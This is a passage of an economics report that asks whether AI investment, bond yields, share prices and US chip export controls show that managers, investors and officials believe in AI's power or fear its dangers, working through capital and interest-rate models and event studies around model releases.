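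What an extra dollar earns depends on how good the technology is and how much equipment the company already has. In the model, yearly output is z^(1−α) × K^α, where K is the stock of capital, z is productivity and α is the capital share, which they set at one third. An extra dollar of capital adds α × (z/K)^(1−α) to output, and this amount shrinks as K grows. The company keeps building until the extra output only just covers the cost:

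α × (z/K)^(1−α) = r + δ

Here r is the return that investors require and δ is the rate at which equipment loses value. Solving for K gives the stock of capital the company wants:

K = z × (α / (r + δ))^(1/(1−α))

The desired stock is proportional to productivity. If a company's AI equipment becomes twice as productive, the company wants twice as much of it.

This allows Wachter and Wachter to work backwards from spending to productivity. They assume that the five companies' $155 billion in 2022 only replaced equipment that was wearing out. With depreciation of 25 per cent a year, that implies a stock of 155/0.25 = $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 the companies will have spent about $2,452 billion, if the 2027 estimate is right. In the model, they reach the new desired stock in the first year and replace a quarter of it in each of the next three. A new stock of about $1,670 billion fits that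 total, with about $1,200 billion spent in the first year and $417 billion in each of the others. This is 2.7 times the old stock, so productivity must also have risen to 2.7 times its old level. Managers who expected a smaller rise would knowingly be losing money by spending this much.

The result doesn't depend on the 15 per cent return, which affects the old and new stock in the same proportion, but it does depend on other assumptions. If spending in 2027 only matched the $755 billion forecast for 2026, the jump would be about 2.4. The October forecasts barely change it. If equipment loses only 15 per cent of its value a year, because the buildings last much longer than the chips, Wachter and Wachter get 2.2. In slides for a talk in May, they also considered companies that do most of their catching up late in the period, as the real ones have, and got between 3.4 and 5.0. The study is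 a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, and 2.7 is best read as a rough figure.

### From 5 points of growth to 58

A 2.7-fold jump in the AI sector changes the whole economy much less, because Wachter and Wachter estimate that the sector produced only about 3 per cent of output before the boom. If no further jump comes, they find that AI adds about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030, on top of the roughly 19 points that the economy would have grown anyway. Even this is far above the estimate of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who started from the tasks that AI can take over and expected about 0.7 points of extra productivity in ten years.

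The higher figures depend on an extra assumption. Wachter and Wachter suppose that in both 2028 and 2029 there is a 50 per cent chance of another jump of the same size the following year. This gives a one in four chance of no further jump, a one in two chance of one, and a one in four chance of two. One further jump raises the added growth to about 20 points. Two raise it to 58 points, with AI producing 39 per cent of the economy's output.

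They chose 50 per cent because a yes-or-no event is most uncertain at that probability and because published forecasts of advanced AI differ so widely. The companies' spending played no part in the choice. So only the bottom of the range from 5 to 58 points reflects what managers have shown by investing. Nobody can infer from the spending that Amazon's board expects AI to make the economy grow by half.

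The managers' statements about the spending fit the lower end. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October that Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud computing business, could grow by more than 40 per cent in each of the next two years and reach a trillion dollars of revenue in five to ten years. Fitzgerald, who counts such mentions, found none of superintelligence on Amazon's or Google's call with investors.

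Some of the spending also meets existing demand. In the third quarter, revenue rose 103 per cent year on year at Google Cloud, 48 per cent at Microsoft Azure and 39 per cent at Amazon Web Services, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026*. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). A company with a queue of paying customers can justify new data centres without predicting where AI is heading. But some of those customers are themselves betting on AI's future. Wachter and Wachter's 2027 figure for Amazon rests partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use several gigawatts of its chips, and both laboratories rely on investors who expect AI to become far more valuable than it is today.

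### Investment that follows the share price

The managers may also be responding to the stock market rather than to their own view of AI. *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) models a boom of this kind, in which companies invest more when the market values their installed equipment above its replacement cost. If investors overestimate the return on AI, share prices rise, and a new data centre adds more to a company's market value than the company pays for it. A manager who cares about the share price will build it even if she doubts that AI is worth much.

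Caballero's main point is that temporary over-optimism can leave a lasting increase in AI equipment. This equipment does work that people used to do, so more income goes to the owners of capital. They save a larger share as they get richer, which lowers interest rates and makes it profitable to keep much more equipment running. An economy with a lot of AI capital can therefore maintain it. Investors with accurate expectations would never build that much from a low starting point, but over-optimistic investors can. Their optimism fades as the expected returns fail to appear. If companies have built enough by then, share prices fall but the equipment stays in use. If they haven't, investment collapses as well. Mild optimism that lasts can therefore lead to enough building when stronger optimism that investors soon abandon does not.

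The paper's numbers are illustrations, so it doesn't estimate how much of today's spending is speculative, but it weakens the inference from spending to belief. If Caballero's mechanism is at work, the spending reflects what shareholders expect and may reveal little about what the people who run the companies believe. The shareholders would still believe in AI's power, even if they were mistaken. If AI later succeeded, that would not settle whether they had good reasons in 2026, because their mistake could have paid for the equipment that made AI a success. Wachter and Wachter accept the same limit on their own method, which can recover only the jump that managers think has happened.

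The October results offer a small test. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 per cent on 29 October, which Chittum describes as the worst trading day in its history. Amazon published its results that evening and still said it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. A company that followed the market would have had some reason to hesitate. But a single day is weak evidence, and investors were also worried about slowing growth in Google's search business. If Alphabet and Amazon cut their plans after a long fall in their shares, Caballero's account would look much stronger.

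### Spending to keep up with rivals

Wachter and Wachter themselves raise a different objection. In a race where the winner takes most of the market, each company may invest as though it will win. They cite Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, who showed in 1980 that such races lead companies as a group to invest too much in research. If five companies each expect to win half the market, their plans add up to two and a half times the whole market. Their total spending is then more than any one consistent view of AI would justify.

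Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company, assuming it will be the only survivor. The implied jump is 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. Even on this assumption, the managers of every company appear to expect a large gain.

The company-by-company calculation leaves out spending to protect an existing business. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company invests $100 billion in AI and needs $40 billion a year in return to break even. It expects only $15 billion a year in new profits, but it also expects to lose $25 billion a year from its existing products if competitors have better AI, so the investment breaks even. An observer who uses Wachter and Wachter's condition would attribute the whole $40 billion to the productivity of the new equipment, though the company expects only $15 billion of it to be new profit. Alphabet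 may be in a similar position. Chittum quotes a report that investors fear AI is "cannibalizing the franchise" in search, whose revenue growth slowed from 17 per cent to 12 per cent in one quarter.

Spending of this kind still shows some belief in AI's power. A manager who fears losing $25 billion a year to a competitor's AI must think that AI can attract customers on a large scale. Her spending implies less optimism about her own company's prospects than the simple calculation suggests, but no less confidence in the technology.

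A board that doubts AI may also spend for fear of being left behind. Wachter and Wachter's model includes a term for uncertain jumps, and with it one can work out which bets would justify the same stock of equipment as a certain 2.7-fold jump. An even chance of a jump of about 4.9 would do, with nothing gained otherwise, and so would a one in five chance of a jump of about 13.5. (The calculation treats managers as indifferent to risk.) An observer therefore can't tell a confident manager with moderate expectations from a doubtful one who sees a small chance of something enormous. Both have to take that possibility seriously. (Investors can have a further reason to buy AI shares, as insurance in case AI costs them their own income.)

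Only pure imitation of competitors could explain the spending without any belief in AI's power. The companies' falling cash flow makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because shareholders bear most of the loss if the spending fails. Someone in these companies, or among their owners, very probably thinks AI has a real chance of being worth trillions. The spending is good evidence of belief in AI's power in that modest sense, but it does little to show that anyone expects superintelligence.

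### What fear of extinction would do to the spending

Wachter and Wachter don't consider extinction, so the following arithmetic is an addition to their model and not a result of theirs. Let h be the extinction hazard, the yearly probability of an event that ends human life. A company that buys a dollar of equipment now has, a year later, the equipment's earnings plus the 75 cents that the equipment is still worth. With probability h nobody is left to enjoy either. The company therefore counts the whole amount only with probability 1 − h, and each dollar now has to earn

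(1 + r)/(1 − h) − 1 + δ

a year, in place of r + δ. With no hazard this is 40 per cent, as before. The table uses the same figures as Wachter and Wachter: a required return of 15 per cent, depreciation of 25 per cent and a capital share of one third.

| Yearly hazard | Chance of extinction within ten years | Return each dollar must earn | Desired capital, compared with no hazard | Desired capital after a 2.7-fold jump, compared with 2022 |
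|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 100% | 2.7 times |
| 1% | 10% | 41% | 96% | 2.6 times |
| 3% | 26% | 44% | 88% | 2.4 times |
| 10% | 65% | 53% | 66% | 1.8 times |
| 25% | 94% | 78% | 36% | 1.0 times |

An extinction risk of 1 per cent a year cuts the desired stock of equipment by about 4 per cent, and a risk of 10 per cent a year cuts it by about 34 per cent. A manager who believed the higher figure would think humanity more likely than not to be extinct within ten years, yet she would still want almost twice as much equipment as in 2022. The risk would have to reach about 25 per cent a year to cancel the expected jump.

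Amodei put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent but gave no date. If the risk is spread over ten years and every catastrophe is counted as extinction, his estimate corresponds to roughly 1 to 3 per cent a year. A manager who shared it would invest between 4 and 12 per cent less than one who had no fear. For comparison, Fitzgerald's total for the four companies' 2026 plans rose by about 14 per cent between January and October.

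An outside observer cannot detect a reduction of that size, because she sees what the company spends but not what it would have spent without the fear. Many pairs of beliefs lead to the same amount. A 2.7-fold jump with no hazard justifies the spending of 2024 to 2027, as does a 3.1-fold jump with a hazard of 3 per cent or a 4.1-fold jump with a hazard of 10 per cent. All of these jumps lie within the range of 2.2 to 5.0 that Wachter and Wachter get by changing only their assumptions about depreciation and timing. The uncertainty about how much managers expect from AI is thus larger than the effect of even an extreme fear of it.

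The table also exaggerates how much the spending could show about fear, because it compares a manager who is afraid now with one who was not afraid in 2022. If she was equally afraid in 2022, the hazard reduced the old and new stocks in the same proportion, so it cancels out of the comparison, as r does. Fear would slow the growth in spending only if it had increased since 2022. A catastrophe that left some people alive and the data centres standing would reduce the return on those centres by less than extinction would.

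She might see a company raise its spending after its leaders have warned of disaster, and Alphabet is close to an example. In September the head of its AI laboratory agreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown, and in October the company said it expected its capital expenditure to "increase significantly" in 2027. On this arithmetic the two are consistent, because someone who took the danger seriously and owned shares in Alphabet would want the company to spend slightly less than it otherwise would, but still far more than it did before.

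### When the company's own data centres add to the danger

The calculation assumes that h stays the same whatever the company builds. Someone who fears AI may well think that more computing power increases the danger. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company worth $4 trillion believes every extra $1 billion of data centres raises the yearly chance of extinction by one in a million. Each extra $1 billion then brings shareholders an expected loss of $4 million a year, so each dollar has to earn 40.4 cents instead of 40, and the company wants about 1.5 per cent less equipment.

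The same one-in-a-million risk of extinction means about 8,000 expected deaths a year worldwide. A company that counted each death as a loss of even $1 million would add $8 billion a year to the cost of a $1 billion investment, so it would not build. Managers who approve such spending therefore probably don't both believe that their own data centres add this much to that risk and give strangers' lives anything like full weight. They may think the added risk is far smaller, or care mainly about shareholders, or expect competitors to build the same capacity if they hold back.

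Spending on data centres is also an unusually poor indicator of investors' fear of extinction, because chips have to repay their cost quickly if they are to repay it at all. When a dollar invested must earn 40 cents a year, a small chance of extinction adds little to the required return. Wachter and Wachter assume that capital in the rest of the economy loses only 7 per cent of its value a year and that investors accept a return of 5 per cent on it. On those figures, a 1 per cent annual chance of extinction reduces the desired stock of that capital by about 12 per cent, three times the reduction for AI equipment. If investors in general feared extinction, they would cut spending on factories and other assets that take decades to repay their cost by more than they cut spending on AI chips.

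## Bond and share prices

If investors thought humanity had a 1 per cent chance of dying out each year, they would value a payment due in thirty years at about a quarter less, because the chance that anyone would be left to collect it is 0.99^30, or 74 per cent. Governments sell thirty-year bonds, which investors trade every day. Bond prices might therefore show a fear of extinction that spending on chips cannot, and bond buyers, unlike the laboratories, gain nothing by looking worried.

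A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by holding it until it pays. When the price rises, the yield falls. A bond that pays $100 in ten years yields 4 per cent if it costs $67.56 and 3 per cent if it costs $74.41. The real interest rate is the yield after inflation.

### Why hope and fear both raise interest rates

People who expect to be far richer or dead in ten years have little reason to save now. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) therefore argue, in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, that real interest rates would rise if investors expected AI either to make the world economy grow by more than 30 per cent a year or to cause human extinction. In both cases, investors would save less and borrow more, which would push rates up.

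The formula comes from the choice of a single saver, who gives up a dollar of spending today, lends it at the real rate r, and spends the proceeds next year. She values next year's spending less because she is impatient (ρ) and because she may not be alive to enjoy it (the extinction hazard h). Growth also lowers its value, because an extra dollar is worth less to someone richer. In the standard model, if her spending grows by 1 per cent, the value of an extra dollar falls by about γ per cent, where γ measures her aversion to risk. She keeps lending only if r makes up for all three effects.

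Uncertainty works the other way. If she can't tell whether she will be rich or poor, she saves more, because a dollar would be worth so much to her if she were poor. With g for expected growth and v for its variance, which measures how uncertain it is, the result is approximately

r = ρ + γg + h − ½γ²v

Chow and colleagues count h as part of ρ and use a different letter for risk aversion, but the formula is the same. With ρ at 1 per cent, γ at 1 and no uncertainty, the real rate is 3 per cent when growth is 2 per cent, and 31 per cent when growth is 30 per cent.

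The table uses invented beliefs, with ρ at 1 per cent and γ at 2.

| What investors expect | Growth | Yearly extinction hazard | Standard deviation of growth | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 1% | 0 | 0 | 3% |
| Riches | 3% | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| Danger | 1% | 4% | 0 | 7% |
| Some of each | 2% | 2% | 0 | 7% |
| Riches, but very uncertain ones | 3% | 0 | 14% | 3% |

From a rate of 7 per cent, an observer can infer that investors expect something unusual, but not whether they are hopeful or afraid, because the rate depends on several unknowns. For the same reason, a rate of 3 per cent doesn't prove that they expect nothing.

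Under some assumptions, however, only fear of extinction would raise real interest rates. People may care mainly about how their spending compares with their neighbours', in which case growth that makes everyone richer leaves an extra dollar as valuable as before. Or new products worth buying may keep appearing however rich people become. Chow and colleagues point out that, in the extreme version of either case, expected extinction would raise real rates but expected riches would not. To treat a sharp rise as evidence of belief in danger, someone would first have to show that one of these extreme versions is close to the truth.

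The evidence that expected growth raises real interest rates is better than the evidence that fear of extinction does. Chow and colleagues used surveys of professional forecasters from 89 countries and found that when expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. But changes in expected growth accounted for at most a tenth of the changes in rates. For extinction, they had to rely on evidence from people who learned about their own life expectancy. People in Malawi saved more and spent more on schooling after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which typically kills by about 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

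Cold War surveys ought to be the closest comparison, but accounts of them conflict. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish posted their argument online in January 2023, they wrote that people who thought nuclear war more likely had saved less. In their academic paper, published that November, they reported mostly the reverse. The comparison is also imperfect because many people expected to survive a nuclear war, and the prospect of surviving in poverty is a reason to save.

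An investor who fears extinction will still save in case humanity survives, but she will save somewhat less, because money she spends today benefits her either way.

Real rates in 2022 showed no sign of either expectation. The American 30-year real rate ended that year at 1.6 per cent, and in autumn 2021 the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond yielding −2.4 per cent. In their original post, Chow and colleagues concluded that investors either did not expect transformative AI within 30 to 50 years or were badly wrong, in which case anyone who saw it coming could make a fortune by betting that rates would rise. The question was still open in March 2026, when Halperin recorded an interview, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), in which he discussed why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth were not yet showing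 up in interest rates.

### Thirty model releases

Because the level of interest rates depends on ageing populations, government debt, central banks and much else, Isaiah Andrews of MIT and Maryam Farboodi of Cornell looked at how yields changed when news about AI arrived. The July 2026 version of their paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Sixteen of those dates fell in 2025.

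They studied two kinds of US government bonds: ordinary Treasuries, which pay a fixed number of dollars, and Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), which pay an amount that rises with prices. They preferred bonds to shares because a share price depends on both a company's future profits and how investors value future money. A bond's payments are fixed in advance, so a change in its price mostly reflects how much investors want money in the year when it pays.

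Treasury yields at some maturities fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average between 30 trading days before an AI model's release and 30 trading days after. The falls generally began 10 to 15 days before the release and lasted for weeks. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that news leaked, since outside testers had early access to some of the models.

By 2025, releases came so close together that a single day could fall just after one and just before another. The researchers therefore ran a regression that estimates a separate effect for each day before and after a release and adds the effects where periods overlap.

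A new model can also disappoint. To tell good news about the pace of AI from bad, Andrews and Farboodi used forecasts of when the first general AI system will arrive from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases, which they call "faster", and later around the time of 13, which they call "slower".

Thirty dates is a small sample, and yields move for many reasons, so they asked how often chance alone would produce falls this large. Their permutation test replaces the real release dates with random trading days, keeping the same number in each year, and repeats the calculation 5,000 times. It assumes that the laboratories' choice of dates within a year was effectively random. The time-shift test keeps the real dates and shifts the history of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. This allows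 for laboratories timing their releases in response to one another, but it assumes that yields behave in much the same way throughout the period. It also leaves out releases after 7 July 2025 because there were not yet enough later data.

The table gives the p-values, the chance of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect on yields. Andrews and Farboodi corrected them for testing many maturities at once. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant.

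| | Permutation test, 15 days either side | Permutation test, 30 days either side | Time-shift test, 15 days either side | Time-shift test, 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 releases | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 faster releases | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 slower releases | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Yields fell around the faster releases and barely changed around the slower ones. The evidence for the falls is fairly strong within 15 days of a release but much weaker over the wider period, and neither test finds a significant effect for all releases together. A further test compared the size of each change in yields with the size of each change in the forecast. The two were correlated over the shorter period, at 0.61 for ten-year TIPS, but the correlation was no longer significant over the longer period.

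Andrews and Farboodi prefer the shorter period if most of the response came just before each release, because the extra days would then mainly add noise. That is reasonable, although something else could also have caused a fall in yields that began two weeks before an announcement.

They checked for this in several ways. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before GPT-4's release, for example, so they repeated the analysis without each possible set of one, two or three dates. The falls remained, though dropping some pairs or trios made them statistically insignificant. They also controlled for surprises in economic data, the mood of the news and stock market volatility. In a separate check, they drew the random dates from Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences and days when the government published inflation figures. At long maturities, the falls around faster releases remained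 significant in both of these checks.

It is harder to explain why slower releases did not raise yields. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were mildly good news. On another Metaculus question, forecasters estimate the probability that AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040. That probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 slower releases and 1.3 points around the faster ones. These differences come almost entirely from releases in 2022 and 2023, because forecasters soon put the probability above 95 per cent, leaving little room for it to rise.

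### A fall that could mean less hope or less fear

If faster progress had made investors expect either riches or extinction, yields should have risen. The first version of the paper, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024, also found that yields fell. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title with "No" and reprinted the paper's abstract. A year later Andrews and Farboodi concluded that investors do "take seriously" the possibility of transformative AI, because news about it moves the prices of assets not directly related to AI.

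They then tested whether investors had changed their minds only about the chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless plenty. A bond payment due after either would be worth nothing, because nobody could spend it after extinction and nobody would need to in a world of limitless plenty.

Suppose a Treasury paying $100 in fifteen years costs $52, and a TIPS paying an inflation-adjusted $100 on the same day costs $75. The Treasury costs 69 per cent as much as the TIPS. If investors come to think extinction more likely and value every payment in fifteen years a tenth less, the prices fall to $46.80 and $67.50, and the ratio is still 69 per cent. A change in the chance of extinction or limitless plenty moves both prices in the same proportion, so it leaves their ratio unchanged.

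That ratio did change around the releases. At maturities of nine years or more, Treasuries became more expensive relative to TIPS than on the random dates, and the evidence was stronger at longer maturities. A changed chance of an extreme outcome therefore cannot fully explain the movements in yields. Investors also seem to have lowered their forecasts of inflation in the distant future.

The test cannot rule out that investors' estimate of the chance of extinction changed as well. If they had come to think extinction less likely and had also lowered their inflation forecasts, both yields would have fallen, the Treasury yield by more, and the ratio would have moved as it did. Reduced fear of extinction might then account for the entire fall in the TIPS yield.

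To put numbers on the possible changes in belief, Andrews and Farboodi used a version of the interest-rate formula with uncertain growth, and applied it to the rates that TIPS prices imply for years more than a decade ahead. They found that uncertainty had changed very little. What remained was a fall of 0.098 percentage points per release, which has to come from growth, from the chance of an extreme outcome, or from both:

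γ × (change in g) + (change in h) = −0.098

Here h has to include the yearly chance of limitless plenty as well as that of extinction. If h stayed the same and γ is 2, investors lowered their forecast of yearly growth by 0.098/2 = 0.049 points. If expected growth stayed the same, they lowered h by the full 0.098 points. Any combination that satisfies the equation fits the bond data equally well. Investors could even have raised their growth forecast by 0.05 points, provided that they lowered h by 0.198 points.

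Over 30 releases the changes add up to a fall of 1.47 points in expected growth, or of 2.93 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Both totals are hard to believe. Spending per person in rich countries grows by only one or two per cent a year in the long run. For the yearly chance to fall by 2.93 points, investors must have put it at 2.93 per cent or more in November 2022, which is about 26 per cent over ten years. Chow and colleagues looked at real rates that winter and found no sign of such a belief. The totals also depend on γ. Their estimates of half a point of interest per point of growth would mean a γ of about 0.5, and the fall in expected growth would then be close to six points.

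Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the sizes surprising and the model's assumptions implausible, including the assumption that a single representative investor sets the price of every asset.

### Explanations in which good news about AI lowers yields

The people who buy government bonds are not always the people who own AI companies. Caleb Maresca's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), as Andrews and Farboodi describe it, builds on this difference. Suppose the buyers of government bonds and the holders of shares each account for half of all spending, and both expect 1 per cent growth. With ρ at 1 per cent and γ at 2, the real rate is 3 per cent. Good news about AI raises the shareholders' expected growth to 5 per cent and lowers the bond buyers' to zero, because the bond buyers expect AI to make their work less valuable. Average expected growth rises from 1 to 2.5 per cent, but the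 bond buyers now save more, and the rate falls to 1 per cent.

Chow and colleagues had considered unequal gains and thought the problem overrated. They argued that investors influence prices roughly in proportion to their wealth, so even if only a small elite became rich, its wish to spend early would push rates up. They also argued that growth of 30 per cent a year would be impossible unless the benefits spread widely. Their reply is strongest if the newly rich also trade government bonds in large amounts, whereas Maresca's mechanism works only if they stay mostly in riskier assets.

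In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) had earlier reached the opposite result from a different assumption. In this model, AI will take over work from people, and each household will control a share of the automated labour that depends on its wealth when AI arrives. Households therefore compete to build up wealth beforehand. They accept lower earnings from capital because it will give them a claim on AI, while one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent without the competition. Belief in AI's power can therefore push interest rates up or down, even without belief in its danger.

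Caballero's speculative boom offers a third possibility, because the savings of the people it enriches hold interest rates down.

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron offer a different explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors Are Long in AI* (2026). If AI makes the economy grow faster, the government will collect more tax and find its debt easier to repay. Investors would then see Treasuries as safer and accept a lower yield, even if they valued future money as before. Andrews and Farboodi could test this with credit default swaps, which insure lenders against default. The price of five-year insurance on US government debt mostly did not change around the releases. Yields on corporate bonds also fell around the faster releases, and the gap between corporate and government yields did not widen, as it might have if only the government had become safer. These are weak tests, since AI could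 make companies safer borrowers too, but they count somewhat against this explanation.

All four accounts start from the belief that AI will greatly change incomes, savings or tax revenue, and none of them requires anyone to fear that AI will escape human control. If any of them is right, the falls in yields are evidence only of belief in AI's power.

A release mostly brings news of what a model can do. A rise in yields around news of danger, such as the reports on the Hugging Face attack published in August 2026, would be a better sign of fear of AI, because news of an attack gives investors little reason to expect faster growth. Andrews and Farboodi's sample ends in December 2025, too early to include those reports.

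### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in the original study were closed, available only through the company that made them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, modify and run. Its sample was 47 releases, 24 closed and 23 open, from developers including Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek.

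In the 15 trading days either side of a closed release, the 30-year Treasury yield fell by 13 to 18 basis points relative to its trend, and around an open release it rose by 11 to 15. The statistical evidence is stronger for the fall. In some of Björkegren's tests, the rise was not clearly distinguishable from the trend. TIPS yields moved about half as much. When he pooled all the releases, the effect was close to zero.

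This partly resolves the puzzle about size. Björkegren calculates that the closed releases of 2023 and 2024 alone would have lowered long-term yields by a total of 1.5 percentage points, when yields averaged around 4.25 per cent. If open releases pushed yields back up, investors need not have changed their beliefs over the period nearly as much as that total implies.

Open and closed models use similar technology, and forecasts of general AI moved by similar amounts around releases of both. If investors were simply learning how soon powerful AI would arrive, yields should have moved the same way in both cases, but they did not. Björkegren could not explain the difference by how capable the models were, how far they lagged behind the best one, or whether the open ones were Chinese.

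He also found no consistent difference between releases that brought the Metaculus forecast forward and those that pushed it back. This is a problem for Andrews and Farboodi, whose result depends on that division. As part of their reply, they added releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their sample. Yields still fell around the releases that brought the forecast forward, though with less statistical significance.

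Fear of AI could explain why yields rose around open releases and fell around closed ones. Critics of open models, among them Yudkowsky, say that anyone can strip out the safeguards and that no company can recall a model once it is released. An investor who agreed might think that each open release made extinction more likely and so save less, which would raise yields. For fear to explain the fall as well, the investor would also have to think that closed releases made extinction less likely, perhaps by keeping the careful laboratories ahead. A simpler explanation seems to be that investors care about who will earn the money. Closed models concentrate profits in a few technology companies, whereas open ones let many firms build their own systems, for which they may need to borrow. Björkegren mentions both explanations without choosing between them. He also allows that the release dates may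 have coincided with other events that moved bonds.

### Share prices

Shareholders of AI companies are betting on AI more directly than bondholders are, but Chow and colleagues give several reasons for caution in using share prices to measure expectations about AI. Extinction would make every share worthless, so a rising price can reflect only hopes for AI that goes well. Even if AI does go well, the companies may not keep their profits, because a government could seize a laboratory whose technology had become powerful enough, or a laboratory could have promised to give its profits away. Some of the most important companies have no listed shares, and Anthropic had none until November 2026. Expected riches also do not always raise share prices, because they raise the interest rate that investors use to value distant profits.

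A little algebra shows how the last point works. In the simplest model, dividends across the whole stock market grow at the same rate as spending, and a share is worth its yearly dividend divided by r − g. If we put in the formula for r, without the term for uncertainty, the price for each dollar of dividends is

1 / (ρ + h + (γ − 1)g)

Fear raises h, which always lowers the price, while higher expected growth lowers the price if γ is above 1 and raises it if γ is below 1. With ρ at 2 per cent, γ at 2, growth of 1 per cent and no hazard, the price is 33 times the dividend. It falls to 20 times the dividend if investors raise their growth forecast to 3 per cent, and also if they instead come to expect a 2 per cent yearly hazard, so hope and fear again have the same effect. If γ is 0.5, however, growth of 3 per cent raises the price from 67 times the dividend to 200, while a 2 per cent hazard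 lowers it to 29. In that case, an observer who saw interest rates rise and share prices collapse could conclude that investors were afraid. Economists disagree about which case is realistic, and the models they use to explain share prices typically assume a different value of γ from the ones they use to explain the wider economy.

The S&P 500 and the shares of the chip maker Nvidia did not react clearly to the 30 releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied. It would be odd for news about AI to move 20-year government bonds but not the shares of a company that sells AI chips. However, share prices are volatile enough to hide a modest reaction, and investors may have priced in Nvidia's gains earlier.

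Finally, a high share price can be a sign of fear, as the economist Andrew Chen argues in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a paper that is, by its own account, AI-generated. In his model, an investor worries that an AI boom will destroy her income. Shares in AI companies would soar in the same boom, so she buys them as insurance and will pay more than their expected profits justify.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. An investor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of an AI boom next year. An AI share pays $1 without a boom and $3 with one, and a bond pays $1 either way. Her γ is 2, so if the boom halves her income, a dollar received in the boom is worth four times as much to her as a dollar today. For simplicity, the example assumes she is not impatient.

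| What she expects the boom to do to her | Value to her of a dollar in the boom | What she will pay for the share | What she will pay for the bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double her income | $0.25 | $0.98 | $0.93 |
| Leave her income unchanged | $1.00 | $1.20 | $1.00 |
| Halve her income | $4.00 | $2.10 | $1.30 |
| Kill her and everyone else | $0 | $0.90 | $0.90 |

The investor who expects to lose her income pays more than twice as much for the share as the one who expects to grow rich, though they agree about the company and the chance of a boom. She also pays more for the bond, so she accepts a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi mention Chen's mechanism because it could lower bond yields while raising AI share prices.

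An AI system produced Chen's paper, but anyone can check its logic. The paper describes a mechanism but does not measure how many investors think this way. The investor expects AI to work, enrich its owners and leave her behind, and a few shares are enough to protect her. Her fear follows from believing in AI's power, and is not the belief in AI's danger that concerns this report. In the last row of the table, which covers extinction, the investor offers almost the same prices as the one who expects to double her income.

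## Export controls on chips

A government that expects AI to be powerful may try to keep it from others as well as build it at home. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that regulates exports, began to require licences for selling advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. The bureau's policy was to refuse most applications.

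### The reasons in the rules

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau wrote that China was using advanced computing to make faster and more accurate military decisions, improve its autonomous military systems, and design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. China was also using AI to track its own citizens, and it had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. These are all worries about what the Chinese government would do with AI that works as intended. The Bureau did not mention accidents or loss of control among its reasons.

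The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the controls in October 2023 to restrict China's access to chips it called "critical for military advantage". In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, described the aim as delaying China's development of advanced AI and holding back its chip industry. Officials who go to this trouble to slow a rival's AI must think AI matters a great deal, so the controls are good evidence that they believe in its power.

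It is less clear what to infer from the Bureau not mentioning accidents. The law lets the Bureau restrict exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy, so an official who privately feared loss of control might still have written about weapons. The Biden administration's October 2023 executive order on AI did count the ability to evade human control among the risks of the most capable models, but it dealt mainly with companies developing such models in the United States.

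### The diffusion rule and its replacement

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule extending the controls to most of the world. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, it barred adversaries such as China and Russia from buying the chips, capped exports to about 120 countries and exempted 18 allies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also covered the weights, or trained parameters, of the most advanced closed models. The Bureau justified both measures on national security and foreign policy grounds, and said on its page about the rule that they would encourage the "responsible diffusion and use of AI".

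Someone who feared AI itself might have welcomed this rule, because the caps would have kept most computing power in a few countries, where it is easier to watch, and the control on weights would have made dangerous models harder to steal. The same measures also made sense for someone who feared only China, since chips sold to a third country can end up in China and a stolen model saves a rival the expense of training one. The rule placed no limit on how much computing power American companies could use at home. It also left out open-weight models, but this is weak evidence of what officials feared because American export law generally doesn't cover published software.

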